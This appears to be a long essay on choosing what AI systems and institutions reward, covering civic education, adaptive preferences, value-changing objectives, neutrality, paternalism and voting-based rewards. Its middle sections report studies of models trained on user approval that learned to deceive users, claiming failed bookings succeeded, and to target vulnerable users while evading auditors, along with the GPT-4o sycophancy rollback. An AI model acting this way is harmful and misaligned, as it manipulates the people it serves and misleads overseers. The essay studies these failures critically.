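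Participants wrote to the machine and did not argue with one another. A group may therefore get better at reaching agreements while its members get no practice answering an opponent, much as students with ChatGPT produced better practice answers but did worse in the exam. Researchers could run an equivalent exam by giving the same groups a new dispute without the machine and applying the Deliberative Reason Index. A higher index would suggest that members had learned to connect the options they preferred to their reasons, whether or not they agreed.

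A deliberative democrat could reply that groups have always depended on help from chairs, clerks and mediators, and nobody expects an assembly to demonstrate its capacity without them. This is reasonable if the machine will stay. The capacity then belongs to the group and the machine together, and the group would lose it if the company withdrew the service or changed how winning drafts are chosen.

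### Training citizens to a measure

A more basic objection applies even to a perfect measure. Citizens in a democracy are supposed to judge their government. If the government defines good citizenship and trains people until they score well, it partly produces their approval, which then no longer works as an independent check. A company that ranks political posts has similar power over citizens who may want to regulate it. On this objection, more effective training makes the score worse evidence of self-government.

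John Stuart Mill made this point in *On Liberty* (1859), where he feared that a general state education would make people alike, in whatever way suited the dominant power. The philosopher Harry Brighouse gave a more precise version in a 1998 article, "Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy". Citizens' consent is supposed to make a state legitimate, but a state that instils loyalty in children produces that consent itself.

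Public schools nevertheless teach citizenship in most democracies. Some defenders argue that parents, churches and social media would shape pupils' beliefs even if schools taught nothing about politics, so schooling doesn't distort opinions that children would otherwise have formed on their own. Amy Gutmann argued in *Democratic Education* (1987) that a democracy may deliberately pass on its way of life as long as its education doesn't repress rational discussion of other ways of life or exclude any child. Brighouse himself accepts civic education that teaches pupils to examine the state's claims critically, including those made in the lessons.

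Mill suggested how to test pupils without rewarding loyalty. On disputed questions, he wanted examiners to ask only which opinions people hold and on what grounds, never which opinion is true. An app could follow his rule by having people who support closing the bus route score how well Maya states their case. Freedom of conscience also constrains civic education. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the US Supreme Court ruled that state schools may not force pupils to salute the flag.

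These replies apply only partly to a feed. Hannah Arendt argued in "The Crisis in Education" that education has no place in politics, because anyone who tries to educate adults really wants to act as their guardian. Schooling also ends, and parents can read the textbooks and complain to an elected board. But when Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74% had noticed nothing. Those participants had consented to a study, whereas users of a platform might never know that anyone was trying to change how they felt about their opponents.

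Defenders of democratic ranking can answer that feeds are never neutral. Jia and colleagues argue that existing feeds already embed values implicitly. That is a strong argument for changing engagement ranking, but it doesn't establish that a company should replace it with its own idea of a good citizen. In their first experiment, chronological ranking reduced hostility as much as democratic ranking did, without relying on any such idea. But the evidence for chronological feeds is mixed, because a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found that they had no effect on polarization.

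The objection is also stronger for trust and warmth, which may make people easier to govern, than for knowledge and opportunity, which people can use against whoever provided them. Jon Lauglo analysed the 2009 ICCS data from 38 countries and found that pupils who knew more about politics tended to trust their institutions more in countries with little corruption and less in countries with a lot of it. A corrupt government that rewarded schools for their pupils' trust would therefore give the schools a reason to teach less about politics.

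The same difference applies to a council app. If the app is rewarded for residents knowing when the bus decision will be made and how to object, its success could cause the council to lose the vote. An app rewarded for Maya's trust in the council might do best by never mentioning the meeting.

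## When the system changes the people who supply the measure

An app that kept Maya's trust by hiding the council meeting would earn its reward without making the council any more trustworthy. Any reward based on people's reports or choices has this weakness, because a system can raise the score either by improving a person's situation or by changing the person who judges it. Ratings can also be wrong because of poor memory or careless answers, but those errors don't grow as the system learns. Banning systems from changing people would go too far, since schools and clinics exist partly to change them.

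### Wanting what is within reach

The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an *adaptive preference*, a want that shrinks to fit what is available without the person noticing. It differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. As a test, Elster suggested that if a person is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't be shaping her wish. If the council restored the bus route and the woman who had lost it still stayed at home, that would be some evidence that she now prefers staying at home, though habit could also explain it.

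Amartya Sen argued that measures of satisfaction understate what deprived people lack, and cited a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were an especially deprived group, but a health service rewarded for reducing complaints would have sent its doctors to the widowers.

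Better information can lower satisfaction. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about their situation until a government programme made them aware of it. Then they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Under a reward based on their satisfaction, the programme would have scored as a failure. Nussbaum's list of capabilities is partly meant to provide a standard that doesn't depend on what people have learned to accept.

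An outside standard can be wrong too. In 2009 the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected to dismissing disabled people's high ratings of their own lives as adaptation, because doing so assumes that disability is bad for them, which is what they dispute. A man who takes up chess after a knee injury may come to love it as much as he loved football, and the injury's role in the change doesn't make his enjoyment a mistake.

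### Which self to ask

Some treatments change the values by which a patient would judge them. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in his brain. The current from them let him move but left him manic and unable to make competent decisions. Without it he was competent but bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with it on.

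The doctors had a good reason to consult him with the current off, because he was competent only then. Often there is no such reason to prefer one self's judgment to another's. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have known beforehand and change what she cares about. Becoming a parent is one of her main examples. A woman who doesn't want children might love being a mother, but motherhood would have helped form the values that led her to approve of it. Paul suggests basing such choices on whether one wants to discover who one would become.

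Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should weigh the values of her past, present and future selves against one another. Suppose Maya's school can offer her an intensive mathematics course or guitar lessons. She now rates the course 3 out of 10 and the lessons 8. Taking the course would change her tastes, and she would later rate it 9, while the lessons would still get an 8. If her later self gets weight *w* and her present self gets 1 − *w*, the course scores 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* and the lessons score 8, so the course wins only if *w* is above five-sixths.

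Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom in setting these weights, but a learning system would need a specific number. It would also have some control over the 9. A tutor rewarded for Maya's later rating could raise it by teaching her well or by persuading her that other subjects are beneath her.

### A model in which values change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this problem into mathematics. An ordinary model has one reward function. Theirs, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has one for each *cognitive state* θ the person could be in, where θ covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. The model consists of:

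- a set of situations *s* and a set of actions *a*;
- a set of cognitive states θ;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores every action as the person would score it in that state;
- a rule giving the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, based on the current ones and the action.

An action can therefore change the person's values as well as her situation. Carroll and colleagues say that a system *influences* someone if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

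In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge energizes her, and without one she becomes or stays tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Which plan is better over three days depends on whether we use the scores she gives when tired or when energized.

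| Values used | Nudge every day | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Current, on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Final | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Many people would side with the energized Diana. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea beforehand and is delighted afterwards. A formula that uses only these numbers therefore can't recommend exercise for Diana without also recommending conspiracy theories for Bob. A designer could add information, such as whether the theories are true, but would first have to decide that truth matters.

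Changing the numbers doesn't easily solve the problem. Bob could protect himself by scoring the conversion at −10,000, but the conspiracy theorist he would become could score it at +10,000 for the same strategic reason.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three in the table. Scoring everything by a person's *initial* values can lock those values in, even though it seems to remove any reason for the system to change them. A tutor that served the tastes of a 14-year-old who hated algebra would never teach her any. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would act to keep him one.

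Initial values can also justify unwanted influence. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would hate the life once he had it. A system designed to satisfy his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Using *current* values means scoring each day by what the person thinks on that day. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement do roughly this. In Bob's case, doing nothing scores 10 a day. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, a loss of 110 points, and each later one scores 100, a gain of 90. Converting him therefore raises the total score if at least two more days follow. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the system can earn a higher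 average reward after the change than it ever could without it, the best plan over a long enough period always includes the change.

Judging by *final* values gives the system the most freedom to manipulate, because nobody's earlier objections count. Even if it had only one day with Bob, converting him would earn it 100 points instead of 10. In education, judging by final values would credit a teacher whose pupils were later grateful, but also a cult whose members were later grateful.

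The other five objectives try to limit influence or to choose better values.

| Objective | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural values | Score by the values the person would have had without the system | Still pushes the reluctant poet; gives no weight to a love of mathematics that only lessons would produce |
| No-influence constraint | Serve current values, but leave their natural development unchanged | Forbids any lesson that changes what pupils care about |
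| One step only | Consider only the immediate reward | Can still manipulate for a quick gain; can't plan a course that is dull at first |
| Privileged values | Score by one set of values chosen as correct | Someone must choose the set, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Act only if every self the person could become finds the plan at least as good as inaction | A self who hates algebra can veto lessons that a later self would be glad of |

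The fifth objective in the table also rules out a plan if another acceptable plan would be better for one self and no worse for any other. It still permits only inaction in Diana's case, because her tired self objects to every nudge.

The one-step objective doesn't prevent manipulation, as clickbait shows. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose that headline, while one with a longer horizon may not. Bob's case is the opposite, because the longer horizon makes converting him worthwhile to the system. Changing the horizon can therefore remove one kind of manipulation and introduce another.

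As with the weekend app, adding history to the state would let a programmer write any of the eight objectives as an ordinary reward, but the programmer would still have to choose which one to use.

These are toy cases, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every self's reward function and how each action changes the person. The cases prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a clinic. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count. For example, a good teacher can assign a novel without first solving Paul's problem.

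### Training on users' approval

Experiments with language models show that a system can learn to exploit the people who rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations about personal problems, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes when the user would approve. It also learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error, and to leave out the risks when users were unsure about a risky step.

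Only some of this involves changing what people want. The model told some users what they already wanted to hear, gave others false beliefs, and led others to act differently. All three raised its ratings, and nothing in the training distinguished them from good advice.

In another version, only 2% of the simulated users responded approvingly to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from personal details and behaved well with nearly everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with these users (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being.

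Other language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated users' behaviour was unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify and target such users, but it does not measure how many there are.

Data from real users point the same way, though less conclusively. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to judgements that didn't reflect her own values, or make her act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than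 average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

In some conversations, people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it. These exchanges included the phrase "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow users' lives, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They note that people may simply like to defer to an assistant. Like following a doctor's advice, deferring doesn't always mean losing autonomy. Still, if people gave a thumbs-up to conversations they later regretted, a reward based on those ratings would favour such conversations.

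### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a version of this problem reached ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

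OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

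A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this without anyone intending it. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest reply. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply scores 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one scores 6 + 3*w*, so the flattering one scores higher when *w* is above one-third.

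OpenAI's checks before the release failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the results of the company's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals and later called this the wrong decision. User ratings were a poor audit measure because they had already been used in the reward.

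After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help if flattery stops pleasing people after a few weeks, but not with users who have come to believe it, since they might stay satisfied for years.

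The episode is evidence about approval as a reward, but not about lasting changes in people's values, because OpenAI did not report measuring those. Readers also can't tell from OpenAI's account what effect the thumbs-up data had on its own, because the update combined several changes.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to ask people later, when they have seen the results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised simulated shoppers. Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television and none of the three on offer is 8K. A chatbot that falsely claims one is gets a good rating on the spot, and the shopper buys the wrong television. Training chatbots on such immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the real value of the shoppers' purchases below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing.

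In the alternative method, a second model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator gave a rating only after seeing the result. The result depended on the product, not on what the chatbot had said about it, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes. Satisfaction and real value then rose together. Most of the evaluators were language models, but a study with human participants also found better purchases and higher satisfaction.

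Hindsight corrects false expectations, but Liang and colleagues assume that the shopper's preferences stay the same, so someone who wanted 8K before the purchase still wants it afterwards. Bob, by contrast, would approve of his conversion in hindsight. Later ratings therefore protect people better against being misled about the facts than against a change of values. They are also slow to collect. Simulating the outcome instead helps only where the simulator is accurate, and accuracy is easier to achieve for a television purchase than for a marriage.

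Another remedy is to compare people with an *uninfluenced baseline*. A clinic could give an app to half its patients at random and regularly ask both groups what matters to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values also change through cultural drift and from one generation to the next. If the clinic had no control group and compared patients' answers with last year's, it would wrongly attribute those changes to the app.

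A control group reveals average effects, which can hide serious effects on a few people. If an app shifted the values of 2% of patients by five points on a ten-point scale, the group's average would move by at most 0.1 points. The baseline can also be hard to define. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as "no action" in their clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. In education, the literal baseline is a child who never had lessons, and few parents would want a tutor to keep their daughter's values close to that child's.

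A designer could also subtract a *penalty for induced change* from the reward:

reward = benefit − λ × change in the person's values

Here λ sets how heavily change is penalized. Suppose a tutor's lessons are worth 3 points of learning and raise Maya's interest in mathematics by 2 points. With λ = 2, the tutor's reward is 3 − 4 = −1, so it would score higher by not teaching. An app that got her hooked on its games by the same amount would receive the same penalty. If the designer measured change from her values at 14 instead of from how they would have developed anyway, the tutor would also be rewarded for keeping her values from developing as she grew up.

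The penalty would work better if it applied only to changes that Maya didn't want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting systems according to people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about what they should come to prefer. Diana may wish she enjoyed exercise, and Bob may dread becoming a conspiracy theorist, so meta-preferences could distinguish their cases, even though the numbers were identical. The paper presents the idea as a first step and leaves learning and measuring meta-preferences to future methods.

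A system can also change meta-preferences, so Bob may approve of his conversion once it has happened. Asking him beforehand avoids this, but that approach works badly for education, because a pupil often can't judge in advance what it would be like to care about a subject. Designers could ask people both before and after for *reflective endorsement*, which is their informed and considered approval of how a system influences them. It would be reassuring if the two answers agreed, but if they didn't, designers would again have to decide whether to believe the earlier or the later self.

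Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose how an assistant influences them. A user could ask it to carry out requests, think a problem through with her, or challenge her like a coach. The coach would have to explain its objections, and she could overrule it. Diana could choose the coach when she has energy, but if she can always overrule it when she is tired, she will lose its help on the evenings she needs it most. If the trainer doesn't let her overrule it then, its designers have decided that her earlier choice takes priority over her later one.

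Finally, the measure can come from a source other than the user. Liking an app doesn't improve a patient's blood test results, and Maya's tutor can't easily influence an examiner who has never met her. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about an outside rater, so it can't tailor manipulation to that person as it can to a user.

But outside judges can miss things. Williams and colleagues used other language models to remove harmful conversations from the training data, and the results often improved. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked people out of travelling, which was harder for the judges to recognize as manipulation. And an outsider's judgment can't replace Rosa's own report of how bad her nausea is.

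## Who chooses what is rewarded

Rosa can report how bad her nausea is, but that doesn't settle how much nausea should count against an extra year of life. Even if every measure in medicine, education and public policy were accurate and nobody could manipulate it, a hospital would still have to choose between rewarding comfort and rewarding survival, and a school between rewarding marks and rewarding independence. Whoever made that choice would decide what the system steers thousands of other people toward.

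### The argument for neutrality

Many liberal philosophers think that public institutions should avoid such choices as far as they can. The best-known source is John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), though Rawls applied the idea mainly to a country's basic laws. Extended to public institutions in general, the argument runs:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good.
2. Power over people must be justifiable to all of them, on grounds that each could reasonably accept.
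3. No single view of the good life is justifiable to everyone in this way.
4. So public institutions should not promote one such view.

Some views about how to live may be truer than others even if the first premise holds. Rawls argues that people disagree because the evidence is complex and they weigh it in light of different experiences. A nun and a mountaineer may both think hard about comfort, risk and devotion and still disagree.

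The second premise is about power, and Rawls had in mind laws that a state enforces. An app that prompts a patient to go for a walk is much gentler, and the patient can delete it. But a pupil usually can't leave her school's tutoring system, and a council's system determines who gets a visit. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour a similar requirement for AI. They want developers to justify an AI's goals and standards to each person with a stake in them.

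The third premise affects some goods more than others. Nearly everyone can accept pain relief as an aim, but a public hospital could not claim the same agreement about the faith score in the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Even when everyone accepts a list of goods, they may not accept a reward based on it, because a reward needs weights. The nun and the mountaineer may both value health and purpose but never agree on how much of one to give up for the other.

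Critics object that people disagree about justice too. If disagreement rules out promoting a view of the good life, it also seems to rule out every set of welfare weights, and the council could not allocate any visits. Jonathan Quong replies in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that people who argue about justice at least share some premises, such as that citizens are free and equal. That is true of many disputes about justice, but people who disagree about how to spend their retirement often share many premises too.

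### Raz and the range of good lives

Joseph Raz rejected the conclusion in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which defends *perfectionism*, the view that governments may promote good ways of life. Raz argued that choosing one's own life is valuable only if one spends it on worthwhile things, and that people need a wide range of worthwhile options. He also thought that many different lives are good, so a government can promote the good without promoting one way of living. For example, it can fund libraries, choirs and swimming pools without punishing people who don't use them.

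A learning system can narrow that range again. Suppose the council gives its app a point whenever a resident takes up a worthwhile activity. A hundred prompts to go swimming produce 30 visits, and a hundred prompts to join the choir produce 20. If the app knows little else about the residents, it will learn to recommend swimming to nearly everyone, and the choir may close for lack of members. To follow Raz, the council would have to reward the app for maintaining a range of options instead of for attendance, or keep the choir open whatever the app recommends.

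Raz also held that an autonomous life requires independence from manipulation. An app that frightened a lonely man into joining the choir would therefore fail by Raz's own standard, even if singing did him good. Quong goes further and objects that even subsidizing worthwhile activities treats citizens as unable to choose well by themselves. This objection seems too strong for a library, which residents may want the council to fund simply because none of them could afford one alone. The objection is harder to dismiss when the council's app is designed to change what residents want.

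### When leaving a good out is a choice

Another reply to the argument is that a designer can't stay neutral about a value by leaving it out of the reward. A government that does nothing to promote friendship usually leaves people free to see their friends. But a tutoring system with no term for friendship in its reward may fill a pupil's evenings with practice, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests.

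Defenders of neutrality can answer that neutrality applies to an institution's reasons, not its effects. A school can justify algebra as useful in many kinds of life without claiming that music is worthless. Maya still has no time for the guitar, even though the school's reasons show no favouritism.

It is better to protect resources, such as time, than particular goods. If a school limits an app to five hours a week, it leaves students time for friends, prayer or the guitar without ranking them. Parents may still argue over whether the limit should be five hours or eight, but they don't have to agree on an index of flourishing.

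### Paternalism towards a patient, a child and a citizen

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished *soft* paternalism, which intervenes only when a choice isn't really voluntary, from *hard* paternalism, which also overrides informed choices. In Mill's example, it is acceptable to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

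A competent patient may refuse treatment even for reasons her doctors think are poor. Rosa can take the milder drug even though the stronger one scores better on every measure. If a system worded the options to keep her from refusing the stronger drug, it would undermine her right to refuse without openly violating it.

Soft paternalism can justify more intervention when illness affects the choice. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, ask whether a platform that infers that a user has an eating disorder should withhold the dieting videos she asks for. The answer depends partly on how often the inference is wrong. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 have an eating disorder, and the system flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It then flags 18 people who have a disorder and 49 who don't, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags don't have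 one. Offering help or asking first would do much less harm to those 49 than withholding the videos.

Adults can overrule a child without showing that her choice was involuntary. Maya must go to school whether or not she wants to. It is harder to decide whose view of the good should guide the adults, since her parents, her teachers and the woman she will become may disagree. Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should preserve options for them to use later. On this view, a reward for skills useful in many lives is easier to defend than a reward for becoming a devoted mathematician. But no education keeps every option open. The case for overruling Maya is also weaker at 17 than at 14.

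A council has less authority to improve its adult residents, because it gets its power from them. Residents also can't switch councils as easily as a patient can switch doctors. Much of what a council does isn't paternalistic. A bus subsidy gives people something they want, and a vaccination reminder protects other people. But when a council acts because it thinks residents are choosing badly for themselves, it should at least say so openly and let them vote on it. If it is trying to build democratic capacity, the worry that a government might train the people who judge it also applies.

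### How values enter recommender systems now

At present, the people who build a system mostly decide what it rewards. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google or Spotify, drew up a list of values that matter for recommender systems, starting from four existing compilations that included a survey of AI ethics documents and a large BBC study of users. They discussed the list with about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a network of companies, charities, universities and media organizations, then merged and edited the entries themselves.

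The resulting list has about 30 values, from entertainment and privacy to civic engagement and duty. Of the 29 participants who described their background, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities, and almost everyone was based in the United States. Stray and colleagues expected this bias and added sources such as African philosophies that emphasize bonds between people. They don't claim the list is universal, and they ask who each value matters to, since a recommender affects authors and non-users as well as its audience.

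A list like this stops designers from overlooking a value, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between values. For instance, free expression can make other users feel unsafe. Privacy is a reason for a platform not to guess whether someone has a disease, even if an early warning would help. A company that adopted all 30 values would still decide the trade-offs privately. The professions, individual users, affected groups and elected bodies could each take over some of those decisions.

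### The professions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system with a particular role should follow the norms of that role instead of one person's preferences. They point out that developers already do something similar. Developers usually ask annotators which of a chatbot's replies is more helpful or truthful, not which one they personally enjoy, so the answers are evidence about a standard of helpfulness or truthfulness.

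A clinic could use the same method for the blood-pressure app. It would show five physiotherapists two weekly plans for a patient, one with a long walk every day and the other with three walks and rest between them, and ask which a good physiotherapist would recommend. If four picked the second, a reward model would learn to score similar plans higher. The profession could also set standards of conduct. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant recognizes that some options are incomparable, and helps the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best.

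Role norms, the standards for doing a particular job well, are attractive because they require little agreement about how to live. A nun and a mountaineer have different ideas of a good life but probably similar ideas of a good nurse. Professionals also know things that patients and voters don't.

But a profession can be wrong for decades. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A reward model trained on the first group's judgements would have learned to reward concealing the diagnosis, and most of those doctors would have sincerely called that good care. Role norms also give more guidance on treating one patient than on dividing a budget between patients, and teachers disagree about the purpose of their role.

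### Each user

Another approach lets each person decide what a system should reward in her own case. Greene and Shmueli (2020), in *Beyond Our Behavior*, distinguish conscious action, which reflects a person's values, from behaviour that involves little thought. They want recommender systems to give people a say in what their data mean, and suggest that a system could weight deliberate actions more heavily than automatic ones.

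Suppose a health app offers short videos and walks. In one month, a patient watches 30 videos, mostly late at night, and goes on four planned walks. If each counts equally, the app will rank videos above walks as his preference. Walks rank higher only if a planned action counts more than 7.5 times as much as an unplanned one. The app could show him the month's record and ask which he wants more of, rather than rely on a guess at that figure. His answer would be a step towards reflective endorsement if he understood how the app had influenced him.

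Letting users choose their own goals is the best answer to the neutrality argument, because nobody has to live by anyone else's idea of the good. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorizes a system to hold her to her own long-term goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets the goals. Repeated reminders from a health app are consented guidance if the patient asked for them, but an imposition if his insurer turned them on.

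Endorsement is hard to collect well, though. People often have too little time for monthly reviews and accept the default, so the designer again decides what is rewarded. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that controls with no effect can make users more satisfied, so a feeling of control is weak evidence that users actually have control.

People also give feedback as if they were talking to someone, while a learning system treats it as a score to maximize. Greene and colleagues cite this mismatch as a common reason non-experts fail to teach such systems what they intend. For example, a patient who taps "thank you" whenever the app stops nagging may teach it to nag more often, because it is rewarded each time it nags and then stops.

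Individual choice also can't settle what people owe one another. If every resident chose how much weight to give befriending visits, together they would call for more visits than are available.

### Affected groups

When a choice affects a group, the group's members can discuss it or vote. In the WeBuildAI project (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and organizations that received food each helped build a model of how they thought the charity should distribute donations. For each new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule called the *Borda count* combined the rankings.

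Under the Borda count, the person who draws up the list of options can change the result without voting. With three options, the count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose three members of a group rank a food bank first, a shelter second and a school third, while two rank the shelter first, the school second and the food bank third. The food bank gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and the shelter gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so the shelter wins. Without the school on the list, the food bank wins by three votes to two.

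Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that training a chatbot on the pooled comparisons of many annotators is mathematically equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count, so developers who do this hold a kind of election, even if they don't think of it as one.

### An AI trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough experiment with voting as a reward. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, wanted an AI system to design a money-sharing rule that people would vote for.

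Four people played an investment game online. In each round, one player received ten coins, and the other three each received the same number, between two and ten. Everyone secretly decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she contributes, so she earns most by keeping her coins, even though everybody gains if everybody contributes.

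Koster and colleagues compared three familiar rules. Suppose the rich player contributes five of her ten coins, and the other three players each contribute both of their coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
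| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The third rule rewards the poorer players for giving all they had. But the rich player gets back only half of what she put in, so she may stop contributing, which would shrink the fund for everyone.

The AI system learned its own rule in four steps:

1. The researchers trained neural networks on pilot games to imitate how people play.
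2. They added a formula for predicting votes. In pilot games, people mostly voted for the rule that had paid them more relative to the coins they started with, so the simulated players did too.
3. A reinforcement-learning system tried out ways of dividing the fund among the simulated players, and its reward was the votes it could expect from them.
4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The researchers used the results to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

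Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the rule the system found pays people according to the share of their own coins that they contribute. But it punishes free riders by paying almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The system had no memory of earlier rounds, which kept the rule simple enough to describe in words.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
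| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule learned from simulated players who only maximize their earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees, trained and paid £2 per vote | 62.4% |

When starting coins were most unequal, the AI's rule got 47.4% of the votes and had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

Koster and colleagues say that their approach saves researchers from having to choose an objective. They didn't have to choose between equality and desert, but they still chose who voted, what the vote was about and how to predict the votes. The voters were online workers in Britain and the United States who had learned the rules by playing. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might have reacted differently if someone had explained the rules in words.

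They also worry about a tyranny of the majority. This was less of a problem in their game because the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one, needed the rich player's contributions. The rule learned from self-interested players paid out mainly to the poorer three. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left the group with less, and the rule lost the vote.

Many minorities have no such leverage. Suppose 90 patients at a clinic want shorter queues, ten need an interpreter, and the clinic could use the interpreter's salary to shorten the queues. A system that maximized predicted votes would dismiss the interpreter, at no loss to the 90. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as the law does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight, or even a veto, to the people most directly affected. Either change would protect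 the ten patients, but the vote can't produce it, because somebody has to decide beforehand which groups need protection.

### Elected bodies

When legislatures choose what is rewarded, they have an authority that researchers lack. Greene and colleagues describe voting and referenda as a society's version of reflective endorsement. Oregon provides the clearest example of how a society might choose a reward this way. In 1989, the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments.

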